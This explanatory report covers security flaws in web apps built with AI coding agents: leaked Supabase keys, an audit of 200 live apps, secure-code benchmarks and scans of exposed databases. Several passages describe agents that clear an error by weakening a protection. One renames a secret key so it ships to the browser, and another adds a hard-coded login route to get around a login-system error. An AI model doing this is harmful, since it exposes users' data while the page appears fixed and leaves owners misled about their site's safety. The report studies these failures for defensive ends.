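Before a site goes online, a build tool converts the project's code into files that a browser can run. Developers usually keep keys outside the code in environment variables, named values that the build tool or a server can look up. Some of these values have to reach the browser, such as the address of the tutor's database and its public key. The build tool identifies these by their names. Vite, a common build tool, copies values whose names start with `VITE_` into the browser's files, and the web framework Next.js does the same with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`.

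This is a closed default because a variable without the prefix normally stays out of the browser's files. But the tool checks only the variable's name, not whether its value is safe to publish.

Suppose the tutor's page shows "permission denied" when it tries to load the bookings. The agent tries to use the administrator key, which Supabase calls the secret key, but the page can't read it because its name lacks the `VITE_` prefix. The agent renames it `VITE_SUPABASE_SECRET_KEY`. Vite now copies the key into a file that every visitor downloads. If the key is one of Supabase's older administrator keys, the error may disappear, and the tutor sees a working page.

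A stranger can open that file, copy the key and request the whole bookings table. The owner-only policy has no effect, even if it is correct, because the administrator key's role skips row-level security. The stranger gets all thirty bookings and can usually change or delete them too. Supabase rejects its newer secret keys when they come from a browser, so the tutor's page would still fail, which might alert someone. But the key would remain in the file, and the stranger could use it from another program.

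Removing the prefix doesn't undo the leak, since anyone who copied the key still has it. The tutor has to replace the key, and the agent has to move the code that uses it to a server or backend function.

In this example the build tool's default was safe, but the agent overrode it by choosing a name whose prefix made the secret public. Code can also expose secrets without any prefix, because visitors receive whatever the agent writes directly into the page. One of the Grok applications that Claroc found, a timesheet tool, sent 18 passwords in plain text to every visitor's browser.

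### Counting keys in public pages

A scan of public pages for Supabase keys can easily overstate how many administrator keys have leaked if it doesn't count them separately from public keys. Many of the keys it finds could be public ones, which belong in the page.

A scanner can tell Supabase's public keys from its secret ones. Newer keys start with `sb_publishable_` or `sb_secret_`. Older keys look alike, but each contains a role that anyone can decode, either "anon" for the public key or "service_role" for the administrator key. A "service_role" key that still works is a serious leak whatever the database's rules are. The danger from an "anon" key depends on those rules, which a scanner cannot determine from the key alone.

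## What coding models leave out when nobody mentions security

Outside scans can find open tables and exposed keys, but not flaws that are visible only in an application's server code. Deng and colleagues could read that code because they audited live applications whose owners had published it. Their audit covers only flaws that AI introduced, so it provides evidence about the model's mistakes but not about the platform's defaults.

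### An audit of 200 live applications

The researchers started with 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI. They had found these on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, by searching for a folder named `.claude`, which Claude Code creates, or a tag that lists Lovable as the page's author. They then chose 200 at random from the web applications that had a live public site.

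Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The 800 reports listed 11,150 suspected flaws. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that a person had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined each of these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

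These checks removed 44% of the distinct candidates, so an unchecked count from an automated scanner can be far too high. For example, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports 970 security issues that a single scanner flagged in seven early prototypes, which is weak evidence of how many an attacker could exploit. To look for flaws they had missed, Deng and colleagues had two outside researchers review 20 of the applications without seeing the reports, and the reviewers found nothing new.

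Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and half of those had six or more. The reviewers rated 65.8% of the flaws critical or high in severity. Broken access control was the most common type and affected 64% of the applications. Injection, in which a program treats a visitor's input as a command or as part of the page's code, affected 54%. Faulty login and session checks affected just over half.

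Smaller applications had fewer flaws, but more for their size. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws, and those with more than 20,000 lines averaged twelve. A site as simple as the tutor's would be at the low end, but one flaw could expose her bookings.

Server code contained 52.7% of the flaws, browser code 35.9% and configuration 11.4%. The paper classed only one of the 339 access control flaws as configuration, so it presumably counted faulty database policies as server code. This limits what the split can show about blame.

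### How the flaws got in

For each flaw, two authors read the code, its change history and any comments, and labelled how the flaw had arisen. The labels fell into eight categories.

| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model left out a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| The model took a shortcut suited to a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| The model added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% |
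| The model fixed an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| The application depended on a step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| Temporary code stayed in the finished application | 50 | 4.2% |
| The model relied on a technical detail that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

Unstated rules are the protections an experienced developer would add without being told. One application inserted text from an outside service into its page without first making it harmless, so an attacker could have run code in a visitor's browser. The page looks the same with or without this step, so its owner has no reason to notice the omission. Waseem and colleagues also found, while building their own prototypes, that the AI tools worked from the visible requirements and did not address qualities such as security until someone defined them clearly.

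A shortcut meant for a demo can look like real protection. One application passed the tokens that gave access to users' accounts through a function called "encrypt" before storing them in the browser. The function only converted them to Base64, a format anyone can decode, and included a comment that this was for a demo. The reviewers rated 79% of the flaws from such shortcuts as critical or high severity, compared with 58% of those from unstated rules.

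Other flaws appeared as the application changed. In one case, an agent added a check to a new group of server addresses but not to eleven older ones. In another, the agent got around an error from the login system by adding a second login route with a username and password written into the code.

Some applications were safe only if the user took an extra step. One agent saved copies of the database inside the project folder, assuming the user would exclude them before publishing the code. The user didn't, and people's email addresses and scrambled passwords ended up on GitHub. An experienced developer would probably have known to exclude the files, but the agent could also have excluded them itself.

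Flaws from temporary code were rarer but more dangerous, with 90% rated critical or high severity. One login page let in anyone who typed a registered email address, because the developer never added the password check that a note in the code had marked for later.

The study generally did not have access to builders' conversations with the AI, so it could identify insecure instructions only when they survived in the project's files or comments, as in a guide with an instruction to hide a key using a Caesar cipher, a simple letter-shifting code. Some of the 658 flaws attributed to unstated rules may therefore have come from requests for something unsafe. Chance also plays a part, since the original flaw returned in only about a quarter of runs when an agent later attempted 70 of the tasks again with a short prompt.

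The 91% figure applies to public GitHub projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable. The sample excludes people who build inside Lovable and never publish their code, and people who use GitHub may be more technical than those who don't. Rates were similarly high in the Claude Code and Lovable groups, which makes it less likely that one tool explains the result. The authors did not establish how much security training any of the builders had.

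### Code that works and code that is secure

Benchmarks can show how often a model leaves out a protection that a task requires, which an audit of finished applications can't. Researchers describe a feature, have an agent write it, and run two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set checks whether the feature works, and the other attacks it.

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. Copilot completed short pieces of code at the time, whereas current agents write whole applications.

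Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had six agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. The agents did this for a function, a whole file, and a large part of the project. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results worked. Claude Fable 5 had the best security score, but only 25.1% of its results both worked and were secure.

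In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports files from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, and the feature passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the files with a function that lets a file's creator choose which parts of the program to load, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same function and passed.

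*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that programmers had first written insecurely and later repaired. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes and tests newer models. Its best security score was 24% in June 2026. By September, the best score had reached 37.4%, according to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, also by Compagna, reports 34.1% for OpenAI's model.

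Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits when agents score badly. However, its prompt tells agents to follow security best practices, so they probably score higher than they would if the prompt didn't mention security. The repaired code is public, so models may have memorized it. Compagna removes solutions that appear to be memorized, which lowers the scores of two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 by four points and Opus 5 by fourteen.

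Two other tests gave much better results. BaxBench, in which models write the server side of a web application, is the closest of these benchmarks to the applications in the audit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that 17 of 28 BaxBench applications written without any security reminder worked and withstood every attack. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. Most of the results were secure even when the prompt covered only whether the code worked.

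| Test | Model | Prompt mentions security | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 57% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes tasks, Compagna | Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| SusVibes tasks, Compagna | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| The same tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 87.6% | 46.2% |
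| BaxBench, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | One model, without an agent | No | 93% | 61% |
| 48 tasks, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| The same tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 88.8% | 87.9% |

When nobody mentions security, the share of results that both work and are secure ranges from 11.8% to 86.7%. Better models explain some of that range, but the choice of tasks probably explains more. Wu and colleagues ranked most of their candidate vulnerabilities by difficulty and kept the hardest for each programming language. The best agent avoided these known, difficult vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time, which doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

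In every row, some of the working code is insecure, so a builder who tests only whether her site works can't tell whether it is secure.

### Why some protections are missing more often

Wu and colleagues grouped their results by the kind of protection each task needed. Agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of results both worked and were secure, compared with 18% for access control. Memory safety protections, such as checking that data fits the space reserved for it, go in the few lines the agent is writing at that moment.

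The worst result was for information exposure, in which a program returns data that the recipient shouldn't have. Across all six agents, one of 144 attempts was both working and secure. The exact rate is uncertain because these tasks came from only eight vulnerabilities. Information exposure is also the failure that would hurt the tutor most. Nothing in the code shows that her notes about the children are private, so someone has to think about who will see the response.

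The researchers then reran four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code. For three of them, the share of results that both worked and were secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, while the fourth barely improved. So those three models could write many of the missing protections but had left them out by default. Information exposure still stayed near the bottom, and a general request for security doesn't specify which data an agent should withhold.

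Zhao and colleagues found that giving earlier models hints about the likely vulnerability improved security but lowered the share of working code by about seven percentage points. In the newer test, that share changed by less than three points for the three models that improved.

Working longer also doesn't seem to make an agent's code more secure. In the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the best security score, while three other models took about twice as many steps and did worse. How an agent uses its steps may matter more. According to *SecureVibe* (2026), agents that produced working but insecure code were less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for hidden risks. Training a model on security planning, coding and testing raised its security results on SusVibes by 11.5 points and also increased the share of working code, so companies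 that train models can change the model default.

Wu and colleagues found that agents rebuilding a large part of a project produced secure results at least as often as agents filling in one function. They suggest that existing code leads an agent to reproduce the original flaw, whereas an agent that starts afresh can choose its own checks. This is mildly good news for non-expert builders, who usually start from nothing.

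### Cloud settings written by models

When a model writes cloud configuration, the result depends on both the model's defaults and the platform's. Engineers can describe storage, networks and permissions in a language such as Terraform, and a tool then creates them. If the model omits a setting, the cloud provider's default applies.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform files for 17 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Each model wrote 170 files without any request for security, 170 with general guidelines such as blocking public access, and 170 with the exact checks the files had to pass. The researchers ran security scanners on the valid files.

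When prompts didn't ask for security, almost no files passed the scanners. Trivy, the more lenient scanner, passed four files from a Claude Opus model, five from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from GPT-5.4. With general guidelines in the prompt, those numbers rose to 105, 78 and 51. Half of the prompts at each level of security instruction also included an example of a secure file, which made almost no difference. The four smaller models hardly improved at any level.

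As with application code, the leading models added many of the protections only when asked. More detailed prompts didn't always help. GPT-5.4 fell from 51 passes to 24 when the prompt listed the exact checks, because it wrote more elaborate code that the scanner couldn't resolve.

A file that fails a scan does not necessarily expose anyone's data. The stricter scanner, Checkov, most often flagged missing event notifications and missing copies in another region, neither of which gives outsiders access. Scanners also check the file rather than the running system, so they may flag a missing setting even where the provider's default is safe. The scans measure how often the model leaves a decision to the platform. Whether that creates a security risk depends on the platform's defaults, as it did with Supabase's automatic grants.

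*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) added a human comparison. Twelve model set-ups wrote configuration for 100 tasks, and three scanners checked the results along with 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had about 3.5 times as many findings per resource (an item the file creates, such as a storage area) as the human ones. Shaw controlled for size because short files have more findings per resource whoever writes them.

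The gap was widest for the simplest files. It was almost fivefold for files with a single resource and 1.4-fold for those with twenty or more, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. A non-expert's requests are more likely to resemble the simple files.

Shaw's study is less informative about defaults because 52 of the 100 tasks explicitly requested something insecure, such as a server with open remote access. A model that complied with these requests was following instructions. Without those tasks, every model set-up was still above the human files. But only 15 tasks contained nothing about security either way, and the ratio for these was 4.0 under Shaw's classification and 2.5 under an outside auditor's. Shaw concludes that the data can't isolate what models do by default.

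The people and the models also did different tasks. The human files came from three public collections that included reference examples, which may be better than an average engineer's work.

### Whether people do any better

Human programmers leave out protections too. Every task in SusVibes is based on a feature that a person first wrote insecurely, so the human score for a first attempt is zero by design. Scores on the benchmark, including the 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, can't show whether models do better or worse than people, because the researchers left out all the features that people had written securely the first time.

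Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer in *SecureVibeBench* (2025). They restored each project to the moment just before a programmer introduced a flaw and gave the agent the same requirement. Strict checks reduced 4,993 known vulnerabilities to 105 tasks. The agent's conditions are closer to the programmer's, but the benchmark still includes only tasks that a person got wrong. The tasks are also in C and C++, which few people would use for a web application such as a booking site.

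A proper comparison needs human and AI versions of the same software, chosen without regard to known flaws. Such studies are rare. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies usually have no matching human code, and that studies of public projects don't compare the AI's code with a person's version of the same function. One large comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that high-severity vulnerabilities were more common in the AI-written code, while the human code was more complex and harder to maintain. Because it was published in 2025, it can't settle the question for the models of late 2026.

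Deng and colleagues report their results alongside figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks flaws in web applications. Broken access control affected 64% of the applications in their audit and 3.74% in OWASP's data. They warn against comparing the two figures directly because the applications and the methods of finding flaws both differ. Four automated audits with access to the code will find far more than a routine scan.

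In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) examined 7,703 GitHub files that named an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, as their source, and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. This result and the audit's can both be true, because Schreiber and Tippe counted files, while Deng and colleagues counted whole applications. If 12.1% of files have a weakness and the weaknesses fall at random, an application with 19 files has a 91% chance of containing at least one. The median project in the collection behind the audit has 100 files. This is only a rough calculation, since real weaknesses tend to cluster.

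The evidence therefore leans towards AI-written code being less secure than human code, most clearly in cloud configuration, but it doesn't show how large the difference is for a small web application. Even if the code were equally secure, a site built with AI by someone without security training could still be less safe. Deng and colleagues point out that ordinary software teams also forget plans and write temporary code, but have reviews and release checks to catch the mistakes before launch. The tutor has neither. Without an AI app builder, she would probably not have hired a developer. She would have kept arranging lessons by text message, or paid for a ready-made booking service whose maker had already written the access rules for every customer.

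## Why non-expert builders keep the default and miss the omission

Nobody reviews the tutor's site, so she learns about its faults from what she sees on her screen and what parents tell her. A missing protection usually causes no visible problem. If strangers can read the bookings table, the calendar still loads and parents can still book, so she almost never finds out. She does hear about rules that are too strict, because a parent who can't see a lesson complains.

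### How a bug report opens a table

Suppose the tutor's backend is closed by default. Her table has row-level security on but no grants or policies. When she opens her new calendar, she sees "Could not load bookings: permission denied".

1. She pastes the message into the chat and adds "please fix". She doesn't mention who should be able to see the bookings, because she thinks she is reporting a fault.
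2. The agent grants web visitors permission to read the table. The error disappears, but the calendar is empty because no policy lets anyone see a row.
3. She writes, "Now it's blank, but I know there are bookings." The agent adds a policy that lets everyone read every row.
4. All thirty bookings appear. She asks for bigger buttons.

| State of the site | What the tutor sees | What a stranger can read |
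|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | "Permission denied" | Nothing |
| After the grant | An empty calendar | Nothing |
| After a policy that admits everyone | All thirty bookings | All thirty bookings |
| After a policy that admits the right people | All thirty bookings | Nothing |

The last two states look identical to her, so she has no reason to return to the policy, and her next request is about something else.

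Asking the agent for fixes until the page works also makes an open policy more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 20% chance of producing the right policy, a 10% chance of producing an open one, and a 70% chance of leaving the page broken. If the tutor keeps asking until her bookings appear, the chance that she ends up with an open table is 10 / (10 + 20), or one in three, even though only one attempt in ten produces an open policy. If the right policy is harder to write and succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance rises to two in three. Real attempts aren't independent, but an open policy is more likely to make the page work because it contains no condition that could be wrong.

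Deng and colleagues traced 8.4% of the flaws in their audit to such fixes, and rated 77% of those critical or high severity. Flaws from security rules that nobody had stated were more common. These arose without a bug report, because the application worked from the start.

### Programmers also wait to be asked

Password storage is a good test of whether trained people add a protection that has no visible effect. A site should add a random value, called a salt, to each password and put the result through a slow one-way calculation, called hashing, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords. Login works just as well if the site stores passwords as plain text.

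In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a working day to write the registration code for a social network. They asked ten of them to store passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a ready-made tool for secure storage, and the other half used a framework without one.

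None of the ten students who were not asked for security provided any, including the five who had Spring's tool available. Of the ten who were asked, seven took some step to protect the passwords. Four met the researchers' standard, three of them with Spring's tool.

Being asked for security seemed to matter more than knowing about it. One student, who rated their security expertise at 23 out of 28, the joint highest score, was not asked for security and stored the passwords as plain text. The student with the lowest score, 8, was asked and met the standard. In a pilot, some students who had not been asked went back and added protection after the closing survey mentioned it, so they had been able to do it from the start.

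Twenty students are too few to estimate rates precisely, but later studies found the same pattern among working programmers. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that freelancers, and developers who believed they were coding for a company, also seldom stored passwords securely unless prompted. It also reports that developers who stored them insecurely thought they were following best practice.

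Spring's tool was optional, so the experiment shows that people overlook a protection they have to choose, not that a closed default would have worked. Naiakshina and colleagues cite better evidence for closed defaults. Finifter and Wagner examined web applications that nine professional teams built for a competition and found that the frameworks' automatic protections were generally effective at preventing vulnerabilities. But the developers didn't use the secure password storage that many frameworks supported.

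### From copied code to AI assistants

Programmers also rely on whatever example is easiest to find. In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, summarised by Naiakshina and colleagues, developers worked on an Android app using different sources of documentation. Those assigned to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote less secure code. But in a later password study with 40 participants, everyone who copied code from elsewhere submitted a secure solution. The security of copied code depends on the example, and AI assistants now supply many of the examples.

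*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of an AI coding assistant. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly university students, five programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
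|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Keep file access within one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, gave mixed results. Across all five tasks, with controls for experience and security training, the disadvantage of having the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study is therefore only suggestive, even for 2022.

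On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Participants without security experience also copied the assistant's code more readily. On the database task, they copied 25.3% of its outputs, while those with security experience copied 6.7%.

Codex returned pieces of code for participants to copy, but current agents write and run whole applications, so these percentages are weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The study is also weak evidence about people like the tutor, because participants had to show that they could interpret a for-loop, a basic programming instruction.

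Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password experiment with 21 students and 80 freelance developers. Some participants received no special instruction, while others were told to use AI, to store passwords securely, or both. The student sessions took place in 2023, so they also involved older tools.

None of the five students without instructions added any protection, though none of them got the registration working either. Of the five told only to use AI, two protected the passwords, and one of those took the code from a blog post. Of the five told to use AI and protect the passwords, four protected them. Among the freelancers, asking for security significantly improved the results, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken that effect. Those who used AI with security in mind scored higher than those who didn't use AI, so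 an assistant can help people who know what to ask for.

In the recordings, programmers also respond to visible errors much as the tutor does. ChatGPT recommended BCrypt, a strong hashing method, to one student, who couldn't get it to load and asked how to hash a password without adding a library. ChatGPT then gave the student a faster, weaker method with no salt, and using it got rid of the error. Another student followed every suggestion in one ChatGPT answer except the recommendation to use BCrypt. That student later said they would have stored the passwords securely if the task had been for a company.

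These programmers treated security as something the person giving the task would request, and coding models often do the same. On the tutor's site, that person is the tutor, who doesn't know she needs to ask.

### What people who cannot program check

Non-developers know that AI-written code can be faulty. *From Prompting to Verification* surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers who vibe code. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, and the typical non-developer agreed that it looks correct but hides deeper problems.

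About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, while the non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never check it. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging when they hit an error, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

Practice may explain these differences better than job titles do. Once the researchers accounted for how much people used vibe coding and how much they coded without it, the three groups no longer differed significantly. People who coded more on their own checked more often, but almost half of the non-developers never code without AI.

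The survey relies on self-reports, and "checking" could mean anything from reading the code to trying a button. Only 31.5% of the non-developers had made web or mobile applications, so most were not in the tutor's position.

Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, watched seven livestreamed or lightly edited coding sessions. Neither of the two streamers without formal training read the code, while four of the five professionals did. One of the untrained streamers worked for nearly five hours without opening a file, and at one point sent 31 prompts in a row containing only error messages, saying "I assume the AI knows what it's doing". The same streamer also turned on a setting that let the agent run commands on their computer without asking permission.

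A professional in the same study looked at a new feature that let users add any header to a web request, and asked the AI, "is that a security vulnerability?" The feature worked and nothing on the screen looked wrong, so the professional had to know enough to be suspicious of it.

Seven videos are too few to show how common either habit is, and the people in them may exaggerate for an audience. One professional announced that he would accept every change without reading it because that was what vibe coding meant.

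Careful builders can miss the omission too. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary school teacher, not a programmer, who built an application for managing school trips. She had taken an online course in Google's AI tools, and she wrote a specification, tested the application and corrected its bugs. The paper concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but that non-programmers who use it well can get the applications they need without expert help. This kind of care helps a builder find features that don't work, but to find an open database table, the builder also has to try things that no legitimate user would do, such as requesting another family's records.

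There is less evidence on whether non-programmers understand a security message. The untrained streamer in the study by Chou and colleagues asked the AI about one error, "Is this error important? Do we need to fix it?" The streamer also envied senior developers who could recognise a technical term on sight. *From Prompting to Verification* cites earlier research in which people without training often failed to find errors in AI-written code even after an explicit warning. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) is one direct test of security warnings, but its 76 participants were freelance developers.

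The evidence on whom builders hold responsible also comes mainly from programmers. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) draws on 15 interviews with developers who use AI assistants. One said of the AI, "It should know about these things better than me", and also said, "I'm not sure who's responsible." Someone with no training has even more reason to assume that the AI knows best. But one developer's comments can't show how many customers of app builders think so, or whether they would blame the platform, the model or themselves for a leak.

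### More applications, less skill, less review

The claim that AI has amplified the problem of insecure defaults could mean that there are more applications, that their builders have less skill, or that people review fewer of the changes. More applications would increase the number exposed even if the share exposed stayed the same. If 10% are exposed, that is 100 out of 1,000 applications but 500 out of 5,000. Less skill or less review could also raise the share, and at 20%, 1,000 of the 5,000 would be exposed.

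Only one of the three, the growth in applications, has been measured over time. Lovable's reported building rate has risen by about 70% since November 2025, so the number of public applications has very probably risen too.

The main figure on skill is that 80% of Lovable's builders are in non-technical roles, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The effect of skill on security is also uncertain. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who had never taken a security class wrote less secure code, by about as much as the difference associated with using AI. But in the first password study, knowledge made little difference among students who had not been asked for security. A fall in average skill probably makes applications less safe, but these studies can't show by how much.

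Researchers have directly observed how people review AI-written code, but only in small groups and without a baseline from before AI. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, researchers watched 13 experienced developers use agents. Nine worked within their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, though they watched what the program did and stopped the agent from installing software they didn't want. Even professionals may therefore review less when they work outside their own field, as non-expert builders always do.

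The pace of the work also makes thorough review unlikely. The median project in the collection by Deng and colleagues had 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from first to last recorded change was 8.39 days. A project with both medians would grow by almost a thousand lines a day. Deng and colleagues infer that such projects probably went online without review, but they didn't observe whether anyone reviewed them.

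The videos provide the closest thing to a count of how often people review each change. One professional streamer checked the code after 28 of 54 prompts, while the untrained streamer sent 79 prompts and never opened a file. Both used AI, so comparing them can't show whether review has declined since AI tools arrived.

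## How many applications are exposed, and what is known to have been taken

An outside scan can find open tables that a builder like the tutor never notices. Security companies have run several large scans and reported problems in anywhere from about 5% to 98% of applications, depending mostly on what each company counted as a problem. In roughly 3% to 11% of applications, the scans found data that looks private and that strangers can read. They provide much less evidence about who has actually read it.

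### What four companies counted

UpGuard, which sells security monitoring, published the largest scan in September 2026 as *Everything Everywhere: Systemic Data Exposure in Supabase Apps*. It selected sites by the database they used, regardless of who or what had built them. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) reports that UpGuard collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase. UpGuard took each project's address and public key from the site's code and queried the database for a table called "users", a common table name. Where no such table existed, the database sometimes returned the name of another one as a suggestion.

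UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that advertises a competing scanner, quotes UpGuard's count of those with personal data as 9,104. UpGuard mostly looked at table structure and column names rather than downloading all the databases, so a table with an "email" column might count even if every user in it was invented. A smaller share had columns for passwords or login tokens, and a few had columns that appeared to be for payment card details.

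Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt to examine one app builder, Lovable. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 34,545 kept their data in Supabase, and 24,664 of those sent database entries to the browser on the first visit, before any login. The researchers then made further read requests with the same public key and found email addresses in 10,560 tables belonging to 7,403 sites.

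They also used a classifier, a program that sorts data automatically, to pick out the sensitive cases. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it flagged roughly 4,000 applications, or 15.9% of all Lovable applications that use Supabase. But 15.9% of those 34,545 applications would be about 5,500. The percentage fits the 24,664 sites that sent entries before login, since 15.9% of them is about 3,900, or 11% of the applications on Supabase. Ganglani also says that the 4,000 applications were exposing passport photos and more than 200,000 private messages. Cornelißen describes the passport numbers and chat messages as examples of what the researchers came across, so most of the 4,000 may have leaked neither.

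Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers sites that use Supabase and were built with Lovable, v0, Bolt, Replit or Windsurf. The company found them by running 2,052 searches and crawling 65,643 addresses. Of the 1,072 sites, it reports at least one flaw on 1,046, a critical flaw on 173, and fully readable tables on 39.

Escape, which sells security testing, examined about 5,600 applications from vibe-coding platforms. OffSeq's *How we found +2k vulns, 400+ secrets and 175 PII instances* lists more than 2,000 flaws, more than 400 exposed secrets such as keys, and 175 instances of personal data. One application can account for several findings, so at most 3.1% of the sample (175 of about 5,600) exposed personal data.

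| Scan | Sites examined | What counted | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | About 300,000 domains using Supabase | A table anyone can read | 16,326 | 5.4% |
| UpGuard | The same | A readable table that appears to hold personal data | 9,104 | 3.0% |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Database entries sent before login | 24,664 | 71.4% |
| Crissy Field | The same | Readable email addresses | 7,403 | 21.4% |
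| Crissy Field | The same | Sensitive data, according to the classifier | About 3,900 | 11% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built sites using Supabase | Any flaw | 1,046 | 98% |
| Symbiotic Security | The same | A critical flaw | 173 | 16% |
| Symbiotic Security | The same | Fully readable tables | 39 | 3.6% |
| Escape | About 5,600 AI-built applications | Personal data | At most 175 | At most 3.1% |

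### Why the rates run from 5% to 98%

Several of these measures would give the same result for a safe version of the tutor's site and a leaking one. The safe version keeps lesson times in a table that anyone may read and the families' details in a second, closed table. The leaking version keeps everything in a single open table called "bookings".

| Measure | Would the safe version count? | Would the leaking version count? |
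|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, readable table | Only if the database suggests the lesson-times table | Only if the database suggests "bookings" |
| Crissy Field, entries before login | Yes | Yes |
| Crissy Field, email addresses | No | No, because she collects phone numbers |
| Crissy Field, sensitive data | No, if the classifier is right | Yes, if the classifier is right |
| Symbiotic Security, any flaw | Very probably | Yes |

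A public page has to send some database entries before login, such as the tutor's free times. So 24,664 is the number of sites where a leak could be visible, although Ganglani describes all of them as returning "full table dumps".

The 98% figure has a similar weakness because it includes minor flaws. Just over half of the 6,185 flaws that Symbiotic Security counted were of low severity or informational. Scanners of this kind check for many small problems, such as the expiring security certificates and missing headers (instructions that tell a browser to apply extra protections) that Abbi Labs looks for. These are worth fixing, but neither would let a stranger read the tutor's bookings. In the scan that produced the 98% figure, the share with fully readable tables was 3.6%.

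None of the companies could ask each owner which data was meant to be public. UpGuard reduced this problem by checking the "users" table, since few owners would want to publish a list of their users. Crissy Field found readable email addresses on 30% of the 24,664 sites, but warns that this is not a confirmed leak rate because some of the addresses are public contacts or test data. The classifier removes some of these, but it uses an 85% confidence threshold and will have kept some that it should have removed and removed some that it should have kept.

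Each company's results also depend on how it chose its sites. UpGuard used BuiltWith, a catalogue of the technologies that websites run on, and the Chrome UX Report, Google's data on how sites perform for Chrome users. The Chrome data includes only sites with enough visitors, so a booking page for thirty families would probably not be in it. Many of UpGuard's sites must also belong to companies with professional developers. Crissy Field used whatever Lovable projects Common Crawl had archived, and says they don't represent all Lovable applications.

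Finally, some scans were more thorough than others. UpGuard mainly tried one table name. Crissy Field looked at the data each page loaded and then requested more, which can reveal open tables with any name. Palmer's 2025 scan of Lovable's showcase also followed the pages' own requests, and it found inadequate protection on 10.3% of sites, close to Crissy Field's 11%. The gap between 3% and 11% could therefore come from the method, so it is weak evidence that Lovable's applications are less safe than others built on Supabase.

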